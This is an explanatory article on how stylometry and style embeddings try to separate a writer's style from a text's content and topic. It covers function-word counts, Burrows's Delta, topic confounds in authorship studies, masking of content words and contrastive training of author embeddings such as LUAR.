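# Separating what a text says from how a particular person wants it said

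## Style, content and preference: the distinctions needed

People reporting the same thing seldom write it the same way, and readers who know them can often tell who wrote which version. Stylometry, the quantitative study of writing style, uses such differences to work out who wrote a disputed text. More recently, developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants, have wanted to use them to make a model write as a particular person would, or as that person would like to be written to. Both uses require separating how a text is written from what it says.

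Surveying authorship research in *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, Haining Wang (2026) repeats an example that Hoover published in 1999. One writer says "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her." Another prefers "We could not find the right care-giver for her", and a more roundabout writer might choose "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament." All three sentences report the same failed search, but they differ in wording and directness.

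### Content, topic, style and register

Content is what a text says, so two paraphrases have the same content. Topic is what a text is about. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) note in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* that paraphrases always share a topic, but two texts on the same topic can say quite different things. Style is how a text expresses its content, through choices of words, constructions, punctuation and layout. Register is how language varies with the situation, as between a note to a friend and a formal complaint.

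A commuter texts a flatmate "train's late again, start without me" and later writes to the rail company, "The 18:10 failed to arrive on time for the third day running." The two messages share a topic but differ in register. A colleague on the same platform also complains, "For a third consecutive day, the 18:10 did not arrive on time." The two complaints have the same content and register and differ only in style. If the commuter writes again next month to praise the 18:10 for its punctuality, in the same sort of sentence as before, the content is reversed but the topic and style are the same.

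A writer's habitual style consists of the choices the writer makes repeatedly across different texts. How much of it survives a change of register is an open question. Research on rewriting text automatically often uses "style" to mean an attribute that anybody can adopt, such as formality, politeness or sentiment, and Wang warns that ranking texts well by formality does not show that a program can recognise authors. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, define content, for each application, as whatever the writer may not change, and style as the rest. They point out that most work on style vectors treats sentiment as style, although turning a favourable review into a hostile one changes what the reader learns from it. By the definition of content above, sentiment is mostly content.

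Stylistic preference is how a person wants a given text to be written, which may differ from how that person writes. Someone who writes very short emails may still want an assistant to explain a tax form slowly and in full. Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style*, suggest that a system could recognise a user's style, infer the user's preferences and adapt its responses. The inference from style to preference needs its own evidence. It is probably safer for a letter the user will sign than for an explanation the user will only read.

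### How programs compare writers

Authorship attribution means deciding which of several candidates wrote a text. Authorship verification means deciding whether two texts have the same author. Attribution gets much harder as the number of candidates grows. Wang cites a method whose accuracy fell from nearly 100% with two candidates to 46% with 10,000. Courtroom cases are easier in this respect. According to the forensic linguist Malcolm Coulthard (2004), in *Author Identification, Idiolect and Linguistic Uniqueness*, they usually involve fewer than a dozen candidates and often only two, though the questioned text may be a threatening letter of under 100 words.

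Older methods mainly count function words, the grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but" that occur in nearly every text. Many newer methods use a neural network to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. Training that places texts in a similar style close together produces style embeddings, while training that places texts with similar meanings close together produces semantic embeddings. Wegmann and colleagues show the difference with the written-out reasoning of two language models, Gemini and DeepSeek, on the same 500 problems. The two sets of texts overlap in the semantic embeddings but separate in the style embeddings.

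The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom line is the product of the two vectors' lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. Text A is (3, 4), text B is (4, 3) and text C is (5, 0), so each vector has length 5. A and B score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, while A and C score 15 / 25 = 0.60, so the program rates A and B as the closer pair.

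Cosine similarity has no natural cut-off, so a score of 0.96 does not by itself mean that two texts have the same author. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen therefore report AUC, the chance that a random same-author pair scores above a random different-author pair. If two same-author pairs score 0.96 and 0.70, and two different-author pairs score 0.80 and 0.60, the same-author pair scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons. This gives an AUC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

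A personalized language model receives a request along with material from a user history (one user's past texts or interactions) and writes a response intended to suit that user. Since a history may be long, the system often shows the model only a few items, commonly those closest in topic to the request.

### What authorship methods detect

Hardly anyone disputes that stylometry works when there is enough text and the candidates are few. Linguists disagree about why.

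Coulthard assumes that every native speaker has an idiolect, a personal version of the language, which shows in the words they habitually use together. One of his examples is the Unabomber, who posted bombs to people in the United States between 1978 and 1995 and then had a 35,000-word manifesto published. A reader thought it sounded like his brother, citing the phrase "cool-headed logician". In the brother's cabin the FBI found a 300-word article that shared a series of words and fixed phrases with the manifesto. A linguist for the defence replied that anyone can use any word, and singled out twelve items, including "clearly" and "moreover", that one would expect in any argumentative text. In response, the FBI searched the internet and found some 3 million documents that contained at least one of the twelve items, but only 69 that contained them all, each a copy of the manifesto.

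This is striking, but weaker evidence than it seems. A 35,000-word text has far more room for twelve given expressions than an ordinary web page. The short article was also on the same topic as the manifesto, so part of the overlap may come from the topic rather than personal habit. Coulthard calls the "linguistic fingerprint" an unhelpful metaphor because even a very large sample gives only partial information about an idiolect. He also concedes that nobody had begun to work out how much data characterising one would take.

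Wang describes a 2025 experiment in which Barlow and Nini kept the subject matter fixed by having eighteen writers each summarise the same source text twice, thirty days apart. Each writer's two summaries shared at least one string of seven to nine characters that appeared nowhere else in the data. This is better evidence for something personal and stable, at least over a month and among eighteen people. Even so, Barlow and Nini attribute individuality to the combination of many ordinary grammatical constructions rather than to signature phrases.

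William Labov (2012), in *What is to be learned*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that the individual does not exist as a unit of linguistic analysis, because children aim at the pattern of the community around them and individual variation is therefore "reduced below the level of linguistic significance." His evidence is good, but it comes from speech. Children whose parents had moved to the Philadelphia area from other states mostly replaced their parents' vowels, wholly or in part, with the local ones. Eleven members of the Jets, a group in South Harlem, dropped the final "t" or "d" of words such as "mist" in 90% of cases before a consonant and 49% before a vowel, and nearly all of them individually dropped it more often before a consonant. This evidence doesn't cover writing habits, such as how often a writer uses "which". A difference can also be useful in computer analysis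 without mattering to a theory of grammar, since stylometry adds up many differences that are individually tiny.

The third position is the most troublesome for anyone who wants to separate style from content. Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, accepts that stylometric methods work but rejects the usual explanation. Sociolinguists who study variation count how often a form is used relative to alternatives with the same meaning, such as "swam" and "swimmed". Stylometrists count words like "the" or "of" relative to all the words in a text, and "of" has no obvious alternative. A theory about different ways of saying the same thing therefore cannot explain why such counts identify people. Grieve proposes that authors write in slightly different registers even when their situation is the same.

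He tested the idea on 130 articles each by William Hague and Charles Moore, two conservative columnists of similar age and background who both wrote for the *Daily Telegraph*. The first analysis used the 50 most common function words and a statistical method that finds the combination of word counts that varies most across the articles. On the resulting scale, 94.6% of Hague's articles scored positive and 91.5% of Moore's scored negative. The second analysis used 66 grammatical features from research on register, such as past tense and nominalisation (making nouns out of verbs or adjectives), and separated the two writers slightly better. The two scales correlated at −0.90, which is negative only because they run in opposite directions. Moore's articles tended to have more past tenses and third-person pronouns, which are typical of storytelling, while Hague's had more nominalisations, modified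 nouns and verbs of prediction such as "will", which are typical of exposition.

Some of this agreement is built in, because words like "he", "was" and "will" also contribute to the grammatical counts. Grieve compares only two columnists, asks for more research and does not deny that idiolects exist. But his reading of the pair is persuasive: Moore argues by telling stories and Hague by laying out reasons, and their function words follow from that. One could reply that a taste for anecdote kept up over 130 columns is itself a personal habit. The two accounts differ on what happens when the situation changes, which is why Wang recommends following the same writers across registers as well as comparing writers within one. If Coulthard is right, a program that has learned Moore's habits could carry them into a memo about parking, but if Grieve is right, much of what it has learned is that Moore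 tells stories, which doesn't help when there is no story to tell.

### Whether style and content can come apart at all

An anecdote is content, so Moore's past tenses are a matter of both style and content. Wegmann and colleagues write that fully separating style from meaning "might be impossible," and they collect several reasons. A difference in pronunciation can leave meaning unchanged, but a different word or construction arguably always changes it. Some linguists hold that any two forms must contrast in meaning. In *Syntactic variation and synonymy*, Chalcraft finds this view in a variety of theoretical frameworks and contrasts it with Labov's assumption that different forms can share one interpretation. The sociolinguist Penelope Eckert adds that a way of speaking carries social meaning beyond what the sentence reports.

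Hoover's paraphrases give the sceptics some support, since failing to find the right care-giver is not quite the same as being in a predicament. A joke quoted in the survey shows the difficulty more clearly. A graduate student on a video call with his advisor "feels like the victim of a home invasion". Asked for an encyclopedic version, the language model GPT-5.2 wrote that he experiences "an intrusion into his private living space". This version no longer suggests a burglar, and it could be argued either that the burglar was part of what the sentence said or that he was part of how it said it.

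Wegmann and colleagues still think it is worthwhile to try to separate style from content, but their working definition of style allows some overlap. It requires distinctive patterns that "should not chiefly measure, but can correlate with, semantic meaning." The strength of that correlation can be measured. *IDIOLEX* (2026) trains embeddings of personal style and compares their similarity scores with those of a semantic embedding. It finds correlations of 0.09 for Spanish and 0.19 for Arabic, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Some correlation is unavoidable because a writer can use a double negative, for example, only when there is something to negate.

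However, a weak correlation does not prove that a style embedding is free of content. Wibisono and Wang built simple sentences about food or drink, each with a positive or negative adjective, and ran them through two other style embeddings. A classifier given only the embeddings told food from drink with accuracies of 0.96 and 0.97, where guessing would give 0.5.

Wibisono and Wang also prove that a method can separate content from style perfectly under suitable assumptions, in particular that any content can occur with any style. If all the positive reviews were about food and all the negative ones about drinks, separating sentiment from topic would be difficult or impossible with any method. In *Style or Content?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) varied how much content the styles shared, using parallel Bible translations, which express the same verses in different styles. Classifiers trained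 on little shared content got worse once the content cues disappeared, while those trained on a lot of shared content held up better. Ordinary correspondence is much closer to the case with little shared content, because different people rarely write the same message and one person's surviving samples may all be complaints to a landlord.

A program meant to recognise style can score well by recognising topic instead. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen trained a model to recognise authors on the discussion site Reddit without controlling for topic. It reached an AUC of 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data, but only 0.58 when they came from the same conversation, where the model could no longer rely on differences in topic. Topic can affect even very small features. Wang notes that a person whose available texts are about theater will seem to use the letters "th" unusually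 often, and a classifier will then favour texts about theater over that person's writing on other subjects. A writing assistant with the same fault would put stage vocabulary into a drama critic's letter to the bank and miss her habit of writing short sentences.

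## Countable features and how far each depends on topic

Stylometrists have long tried to avoid this fault by counting things that seem unrelated to subject matter, such as small words, short strings of letters and punctuation marks. But topic has turned out to affect all the main families of features, to different degrees and in different ways. How a program encodes and compares the counts can matter as much as what it counts.

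### Function words and Burrows's Delta

Function words were the obvious features to count first, because writers need them whatever the subject, use them often enough to give reliable counts, and seldom think about them. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) recounts how Mosteller and Wallace counted 70 function words in 1963 to decide whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison wrote twelve disputed essays in *The Federalist Papers*, a series arguing for ratification of the US Constitution. They concluded that Madison did. The case suited the method unusually well because both men wrote for the same series on much the same subject.

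In 2002 John Burrows published Delta, a simple way of turning such counts into a distance between a text and each candidate. It standardizes each word's frequency and then, as Wang describes it, averages the absolute differences:

z(w, T) = (f(w, T) − μ(w)) / σ(w)

Δ(T, C) = (1/n) Σ |z(w, T) − z(w, C)|

Here f(w, T) is the frequency of the word w in text T, and μ(w) and σ(w) are the mean and standard deviation of its frequency over a reference collection. C is a candidate's known writing, and the sum runs over n chosen words. Standardizing lets a rarer word such as "but" count as much as "the", whose raw frequency varies far more. The candidate with the smallest Δ is the most likely author among the candidates.

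Take one disputed text, two candidates and three function words. The frequencies, per thousand words, are invented, and the standardized values stand in brackets.

| | the | of | but |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the collection | 60 | 30 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Disputed text | 68 (+1.0) | 35 (+1.0) | 4 (−1.0) |
| Candidate A | 64 (+0.5) | 40 (+2.0) | 4.5 (−0.5) |
| Candidate B | 56 (−0.5) | 30 (0.0) | 5.5 (+0.5) |

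For A the differences are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, so Δ = 2.0 / 3 = 0.67. For B they are 1.5, 1.0 and 1.5, so Δ = 4.0 / 3 = 1.33, making A the closer match.

Now suppose A wrote the text, but about a childhood memory instead of a government department, and the change of subject lowered "the" to 52 and "of" to 30. The standardized values become −1.0, 0.0 and −1.0. Δ rises to 1.33 for A and falls to 0.67 for B, so the method wrongly attributes the text to B.

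A later version of Delta compares the same standardized values by cosine similarity. In the invented example, it gives 0.82 for A and −0.82 for B before the change of subject and exactly 0 for both after it, so it no longer picks the wrong person but can't pick the right one either. Wang reports that Evert and colleagues tried several distance measures on 75 novels in each of three languages, and found that the decisive improvement in recent versions of Delta was bringing all the vectors to the same length, which cosine similarity does implicitly. They concluded that the pattern of deviations from the average, not their size, identifies an author.

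Most versions of Delta work best with the 1,000 to 2,000 most frequent words. A change in one word's frequency then matters much less than it does in a list of three, but a list that long also includes many content words.

Changing how word frequencies are calculated can also help. The usual method divides each word's count by the length of the text. Eder kept the word list fixed but divided each count by the combined count of the word and its neighbours in meaning. On a corpus of novels, this raised the F1 score of cosine-based Delta from 0.908 to 0.959. (F1 combines the share of a program's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it finds, and 1 is perfect.) The neighbours need not be synonyms, but the method partly addresses Grieve's complaint that stylometrists ignore the alternatives a writer could have used.

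Another encoding records which function words tend to follow which. Segarra and colleagues used it to cut the error rate from 10.8% to 8.3% with ten candidates, although they chose the words separately for each method. Barber audited an application of this encoding to early modern plays and found that the claimed success rate of 93.6% depended on attributing each play to whichever candidate scored lowest. Under the method's own stricter criterion, the same counts gave a success rate of 72.3%.

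### What a new topic does to the counts

In *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution*, Mikros and Argiri (2007) designed a small corpus to measure how far function words shift with topic. They collected 200 Greek newspaper articles by two writers, Dimitris Maronitis and Pantelis Boukalas, with 50 on culture and 50 on politics from each. They then computed 68 measures that are in theory topic-neutral, including word lengths, letter frequencies, vocabulary richness and the ten most frequent function words. For each measure they ran a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether its average differs between authors, whether it differs between topics, and whether the gap between the authors depends on the topic.

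Four of the ten function words, roughly "to", "will", "not" and "that", differed by both topic and author. "And" differed only by author, and the other five differed by neither. Mikros and Argiri suggest that function words build complex phrases and link sentences, and that some topics need more of this than others.

Sentence length depended on topic in a less obvious way. Its average was about the same for both topics, but Boukalas wrote longer sentences than Maronitis on culture and shorter ones on politics. A program that had learned from the culture articles to associate long sentences with Boukalas would attribute the politics articles to the wrong writer.

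Nine of the 32 letter measures also differed between culture and politics. Most of the nine were for consonants that often begin Greek words, presumably because each subject has its own terms. Of all 68 measures, 25 differed by topic at the usual 5% threshold, where chance alone would produce three or four.

A classifier using these measures identified the author of 96% of the articles. It also identified the topic of 79.5%, without using any content words. When Mikros and Argiri kept only the 22 measures that had proved neutral to topic, topic classification fell to 49%, about what guessing would give, while author classification fell only to 93%. This is encouraging because nearly all the information about the author survived the removal of the topic. However, they chose the 22 measures using the same 200 articles they then tested them on, so the selection itself explains part of the fall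 to chance. There is also little reason to expect the list to work elsewhere, since they warn that the link between letters and topics will vary unpredictably from one corpus to the next.

Their classifier had always seen both topics in training. A harder test is to identify a person on a topic when the program has no sample of their writing about it. This test requires people who have all covered the same topics in the same forms. Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin (2009), in *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples*, collected such a corpus from 21 undergraduates. Each student wrote emails, essays, blog posts and chat messages, and took part in an interview and a group discussion, on each of six topics: the Catholic Church, gay marriage, the Iraq war, legalizing marijuana, privacy rights and sex discrimination. The features were 659 very common words and 88 measures from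 a program that counts words in categories such as negation and emotion.

A classifier trained on five topics and tested on the sixth picked the right student 94% of the time. When it was trained on five genres and tested on the sixth, it was right 82% of the time. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time. The test conditions made the task easier, because each test document combined everything one student had said on a topic or in a genre, averaging about 3,700 words, which is much more than a single email provides. The genre test also kept the topics the same, so a student's opinions on marijuana may have helped to identify that student's blog posts. Accuracy could fall below 82% if genre and topic both changed.

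Some changes of genre reduced accuracy much more than others. Accuracy was 100% on interviews but 67% on chat and on group discussion. When Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues trained on writing alone and tested on speech, it never exceeded 29%. Wang describes an early pilot study with a similar result, in which one writer's literary criticism was grouped separately from his own crime fiction, while crime fiction by different writers was grouped together. For nine authors who wrote in both classical and vernacular Chinese, models worked well within one register, but their accuracy fell nearly to chance when they were trained on the classical texts and tested on the vernacular ones. These results are roughly what Grieve's account predicts, and they suggest that a person's essays are a poor guide for imitating that person's text messages.

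The student corpus also shows that a few topical words can greatly reduce accuracy. With a shorter list of common words, accuracy on a new topic was 87%. Adding five words ("catholic", "church", "marijuana", "marriage" and "school") to some 150 other features cut it to 65%. When marijuana was the unseen topic, accuracy fell from 95% to 29%, and leaving out the word "marijuana" brought it back to 90%. The word is almost always absent from the training texts, which are on other subjects, but one or two students happen to mention it, so the classifier learns to associate it with them. In the test texts everybody uses the word, so the classifier assigns many of them to the same person.

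### Character strings and punctuation

A character n-gram is a string of n consecutive characters, counting spaces and punctuation marks. The phrase "the cat" contains five strings of three, or trigrams, including "the", "cat" and the "e c" that spans the gap. N-grams capture common words, spelling ("organisation" or "organization"), verb endings and emoticons, but also stems such as "bio" that come from the subject. They have done very well in authorship tests, but a high score doesn't show which of these features produced it.

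Sapkota, Bethard and colleagues (2015), in *Not All Character N-grams Are Created Equal*, separated the ingredients. The string "the" can be a whole word, the beginning of "there" or the end of "breathe", and an ordinary count lumps the three together. They sorted trigrams into ten categories by position and trained a separate classifier on each. One collection consisted of corporate news by 50 Reuters authors. The other held opinion articles by 13 writers for the *Guardian* in four sections of the paper, and here they always trained on one section and tested on another. Six of the ten categories show the pattern:

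| Trigram category | Example | Accuracy on one topic, 50 authors (%) | Accuracy on a new topic, 13 authors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a word | "wan" in "wanted" | 61.9 | 41.6 |
| Inside a word | "cto" in "actors" | 61.0 | 37.8 |
| Across two words | "e a" in "the actors" | 51.2 | 32.2 |
| Whole word | "the" | 35.4 | 38.1 |
| Punctuation first | "-fa" in "old-fashioned" | 39.7 | 43.5 |
| Punctuation in the middle | "d-f" in "old-fashioned" | 12.4 | 46.1 |

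The two columns have different numbers of candidates, so only the order within each column is meaningful. Trigrams with punctuation in the middle ranked last of the ten categories in the first collection and first in the second. Strings from inside words ranked higher in the first collection than in the second, probably because they pick up vocabulary, which helps identify a reporter who keeps to the same business stories but not a columnist who moves from politics to society. Word beginnings did well in both. Wang reports that dropping every word-like category raised accuracy on the *Guardian* articles from 55.6% to 57.0% with about a third fewer features.

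The comparison isn't entirely clean, because signed opinion differs from corporate news in more than topic. Sapkota and colleagues had also removed quotations from the Reuters articles, and many quotation marks with them, which may explain part of why punctuation did poorly there. Still, the same counts can rank last on one collection and first on another, so it is hard to see how one could give them a fixed rating for topic-independence. Wang concludes more generally that a feature can be called independent of topic only in combination with its encoding, its scoring rule and the split between training and test texts.

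Rare strings seem to contain much of the information about a text's topic. In a follow-up on the *Guardian* corpus, Markov and colleagues kept only trigrams that occurred at least 200 times, instead of at least five. This left 341 features, about 88% fewer than before, and accuracy across topics rose from 64.3% to 73.2%.

The evidence for using punctuation to identify authors is good but incomplete. In a 2007 comparison by Grieve, adding punctuation to a list of common words raised accuracy among forty columnists from 45% to 61%, but the comparison did not test accuracy across topics. Darmon and colleagues removed all the words from texts by 651 authors and could still tell authors apart by the sequence of punctuation marks, though they acknowledge that they cannot distinguish the author's commas from the editor's. Wang found no dedicated study of whether punctuation habits persist across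 genres. Some surely depend on the occasion. For example, a book reviewer who uses quotation marks constantly may have nobody to quote in a letter about council tax.

### Syntax, synonyms and emoji

One could try to remove topic from a text by discarding the words and keeping the grammar. A program can replace each word with its part of speech, so that "the late train" becomes article, adjective, noun, or it can produce a full parse tree for each sentence. An old argument holds that writers choose words deliberately and parts of speech unconsciously, so grammar should change little from one subject to another.

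The evidence on whether syntax is independent of topic is mixed. Raghavan and colleagues gave each author a probabilistic grammar, a set of sentence-building rules with probabilities estimated from that author's texts. On four sets of news articles with shared topics, the grammars and a word-based classifier performed about equally. On poems with varied subjects, the word-based classifier got 56% right and the various grammar models got between 78% and 87%. But when Sundararajan and Woodard trained on one section of the *Guardian* and tested on another, a similar grammar got 24% and a model that predicts text character by character got 70%. Wang reports both comparisons and notes that people often cite the second study as evidence that syntax is independent of topic, although syntax did worse on three of the study's four tasks.

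A feature can resist topic and still identify writers poorly, and an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show whether errors come from topic or from failure to tell writers apart. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, separated the two kinds of error by dividing *Guardian* writers into two groups. In training, the first group's articles all came from one topic and the second group's from another, and in testing the topics were swapped. A program that has learned topics will then attribute a text to somebody in the wrong group, while one that has only failed to tell two similar writers apart will tend to choose the wrong person in the right group. Hand-designed style features combined with part-of-speech tags were the least susceptible to topic, and adding them to other features reduced the confusion and raised accuracy. Grammar therefore seems more useful as a supplement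 to words than as a substitute for them. It also depends partly on subject matter, as with Charles Moore's past tenses, which came from the stories he was telling.

Synonym choice is the closest of these features to the everyday idea of style as different ways of saying the same thing. A reviewer can call almost anything they like "great", "good" or "terrific", so a steady preference among these words is evidence about the writer. Koppel and colleagues argued that the most promising features are frequent words with ready alternatives. A method based on sets of synonyms separated chapters of Jeremiah from chapters of Ezekiel in the Hebrew Bible with 91% accuracy, while ordinary word counts did little better than chance.

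The two books are close to ideal for comparing synonym choices because they cover similar subjects and are full of words that have synonyms. Most preferences show up only when the subject calls for one of the words. Hoover's choice between "attendant" and "care-giver" can't be observed in a writer who never mentions care, and "are" has few alternatives on any subject. Wang found no test of synonym features across topics, so the family of features that best matches the definition has the least evidence of transfer.

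There is better evidence for emoji. Etli and colleagues (2026), whose results Wang summarizes, used texts from 4,697 Reddit authors to test how well different features show whether two texts have the same author. Twenty emoji-based features gave an accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 87.3% for 27 classical features and 89.5% for the two sets together. When the researchers trained on some of Reddit's topical forums and tested on others, the accuracy of the emoji features barely changed, while that of the classical features fell by 26.6 percentage points.

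The sample included only emoji users on Reddit. In the student corpus, by contrast, only five of the 21 participants used emoticons such as ":)", nearly always in chat, and adding emoticons as features didn't change accuracy on a new topic, which stayed at 87%. People may keep using emoji when the topic changes from football to cookery, but few will use them in a job application.

### Why word choice carries both topic and author

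Content words are an awkward case because each can be evidence of both the topic and the writer. Altakrori and colleagues describe writing as a selection from the words a topic makes likely. A document has room for only some of those words, and the same idea can be expressed in different ones, so each writer ends up with a slightly different vocabulary for the same topic. If one critic calls a play "slow" and another calls it "ponderous", each word reflects both the play and the critic.

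They express this as a probability. Leaving aside the general rules of the language, the probability that author a wrote document D is

P(a | D) ∝ Σ P(a) × P(t | a) × P(D | t, a)

where the sum runs over the possible topics t and "∝" means "is proportional to". The second factor is how often this author writes on the topic, and the third is how likely the author is to produce this text when writing on it. Only the third has anything to do with style.

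The second factor can outweigh the third. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two critics write equally many film reviews. Nine in ten of Ann's are about action films, but only one in ten of Ben's. The wording of an unsigned action film review is three times as likely to come from Ben as from Ann. Ann scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and Ben 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the probability that Ann wrote the review is 75%, even though it sounds like Ben. This reasoning is sound as long as both critics keep to their habits, but it fails when Ben takes over the action films. A program that has only word counts cannot separate the two factors.

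A model's score alone does not show whether it recognises authors by style or by topic. Wang reports that a neural network Zhu and Jurgens trained to recognise authors reached an F1 of 0.831 on full Amazon reviews, 0.786 with the content words masked and 0.795 with only the content words. The content words may have identified reviewers by their favourite adjectives or by the sort of product they keep buying. A high score for content words can also mean that a benchmark's topics overlap more than its label suggests.

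### Masking the content words

The blunt remedy is to take the content words out before counting anything. Masking replaces them with placeholders, so that the program can still see where they stood. In the version that Altakrori and colleagues test, which comes from Stamatatos, the program looks up how common each word is in a large collection of British English. It turns every letter of the less common words into an asterisk and every digit into a hash sign, and only then extracts its n-grams. Depending on the cut-off, the colleague's complaint about the 18:10 might become:

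`For a ***** *********** day, the ##:## did not ****** on time.`

The punctuation, the word lengths and the frame "did not ... on time" remain. The reference to the train is mostly gone, but so is "consecutive", which has nothing to do with trains and may be the most characteristic word in the sentence.

Masking is usually worthwhile for models that count words or characters when the topic changes. Wang gives Stamatatos's results on the *Guardian* corpus, where masking raised accuracy from 66.2% to 75.1% on a new topic and from 39.4% to 58.9% on a new genre. Masking lowered accuracy from 80.6% to 78.2% on a separate single-topic collection, where the content words were helping.

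Accuracy depends heavily on which words are masked. Sundararajan and Woodard, using the character-by-character model on the *Guardian* articles, masked only proper nouns, and accuracy rose from 70.4% to 80.3% across topics and from 69.8% to 82.6% across genres. Masking all the common nouns instead left accuracy across topics almost unchanged, at 69.1%. It lowered accuracy by 14 points on a collection of film reviews, though one can't tell how much of that loss came from hiding style and how much from hiding which films each person reviews. This difference between proper and common nouns makes sense because names of people and places depend almost entirely on topic. A columnist who writes about the prime minister has little choice of name, whereas many common nouns are words a writer can choose between.

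Masking has mostly hurt learned models, neural networks that work out their own features from examples. Fincke and Boschee (2024) searched for texts by the same author in a different genre and checked whether one appeared among the first eight results. According to Wang, masking content words by part of speech lowered the share of successful searches from 22.5% to 19.9%, and from 57.0% to 45.9% when the search stayed within one genre. Kim and colleagues (2025) measured how many of the matching texts appeared among the first eight results. The score fell from 22.6 out of 100 without masking to 19.1 with a mask based on parts of speech and to 10.3 with one based on a list of common words.

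One possible reason is that a neural network can learn to use a writer's vocabulary in subtler ways than a table of counts can, so masking that vocabulary harms its performance more. Another is that the masks were bad. A fixed mask depends on the quality of a word list or a grammatical tagger, and it treats "consecutive" and "marijuana" alike. The results of Kim and colleagues lend some support to the second explanation, because a mask that their system learned raised the score to 24.7. The type of model therefore can't be the whole reason fixed masks fail. How much it contributes is still unknown, since Wang found no study that applied several masks to both a count-based model and a learned one on the same texts.

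## Training a style embedding to ignore content

Masking removes words before the network processes a text. The alternative is to keep every word and arrange the training so that content barely helps to tell authors apart. These methods differ mainly in how they find or make texts that match in content but not in style.

### Learning style from author names

Nobody has labelled millions of texts by style, but a site like Reddit records who posted each comment. Researchers therefore use authorship as a stand-in for style, assuming that two texts by one person are usually closer in style than two texts by different people. A network converts each text into a vector, and contrastive training adjusts the network so that vectors for texts by the same author move closer together and those for texts by different authors move apart. This method doesn't require anyone to list stylistic features, and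 the trained network can compare texts by people who were not in the training data.

A common version works with triplets: an anchor text, a positive (another text by the same author) and a negative (a text by somebody else). The triplet loss measures how far the network is from the desired arrangement:

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + m)

Here d is the distance between two vectors, and the margin m is how much farther the negative should be from the anchor than the positive. Training changes the network in many small steps to lower the average loss.

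Take the three vectors used earlier to explain cosine similarity, A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (5, 0). Let distance be 1 minus the cosine similarity, and let the margin be 0.5. Suppose the same person wrote A and C, and somebody else wrote B. With A as the anchor, the positive, C, is at distance 0.40 and the negative, B, is at 0.04, so the loss is 0.40 − 0.04 + 0.5 = 0.86. Suppose training then moves C to (4, 3) and B to (0, 5). The distances become 0.04 and 0.20, which is the right order, but the gap is still smaller than the margin, so the loss is 0.34. Once B reaches (−3, 4), its distance from A is 0.72. The sum is then −0.18, so the loss is 0 and this triplet has no further effect on the network.

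### The shortcut through subject matter

The formula has no term for style. A network can lower the loss by using anything that an author's texts share and other people's texts lack, and subject matter is an obvious candidate. For example, a network that has learned only to recognise subjects might place two texts at distance 0 if they share a subject and 1 if they don't. In this example, the anchor is a theater review and the margin is again 0.5.

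| Positive (same author) | Negative (other author) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Theater | Cricket | 0 |
| Theater | Theater | 0.5 |
| Cricket | Cricket | 0.5 |
| Cricket | Theater | 1.5 |

If people mostly write about their own subjects and the negatives are chosen without regard to subject, most triplets look like the top row. The network then reaches a loss of zero by recognizing subjects, without learning anything about style. In the bottom row, relying on subject increases the loss.

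The Bible experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how heavily a style classifier can rely on content. They trained a classifier to tell two translations apart using passages that the translations did not share. It was right 94.9% of the time when the test passages also differed, but only 55.3% of the time when both translations covered the same passages, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained on fully shared passages scored between 86% and 89% regardless of how many passages the translations shared in the test data. Sharing two fifths of the passages in training gave 75.5% on the fully shared test, and sharing four fifths gave 86.7%, as good as sharing them all. Partial control of content can therefore provide much of the benefit of full control, at least with two fixed translations, whose styles are far more uniform than any person's.

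Liu and colleagues also tracked how much content their classifier retained during training. It started from RoBERTa, a network already trained on large amounts of ordinary text, whose vectors contain a good deal of meaning. At intervals, they tested whether a simple projection of the classifier's internal vectors could find the same passage in another translation. After twenty passes through the training data, this worked less than 20% of the time for the classifier trained on shared passages, but still more than 80% of the time for the one trained without any. The content is there from the start, and training removes it only when it doesn't help the classifier. This matters for style embeddings because nearly all of them start from a similar network.

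### LUAR, an author embedding without content control

LUAR, a widely used author embedding, has no special measures against the shortcut. Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* to compute one vector for a collection of short texts by one person, because a single comment may show few of its author's habits.

During training, LUAR takes between one and sixteen consecutive texts by an author and picks a random excerpt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) from each. SBERT, a network built to produce semantic embeddings, turns each excerpt into a vector. Another layer relates the excerpts to each other. The network then keeps the largest value in each position across the vectors and converts the result into 512 numbers. Training also adjusts SBERT, so its vectors need not remain semantic embeddings.

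Each training step compares 256 collections, two from each of 128 authors. Every collection therefore has one partner by the same author and 254 collections by other people. The loss for collection i with partner j is

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s(i, j) / τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k) / τ) ]

where s is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all 255 other collections. The triplet loss is a special case of this approach. The constant τ is 0.01, which makes the loss very sensitive to close rivals. If the partner scores 0.80 and a stranger's collection scores 0.78, the stranger's term in the sum is about a seventh of the partner's. A stranger at 0.60 contributes practically nothing. Training thus concentrates on the strangers whose collections are hardest to tell from the author's, and some of them will happen to write about the same things. This probably gives LUAR some accidental protection against the shortcut,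 though nobody chose the comparisons for that purpose.

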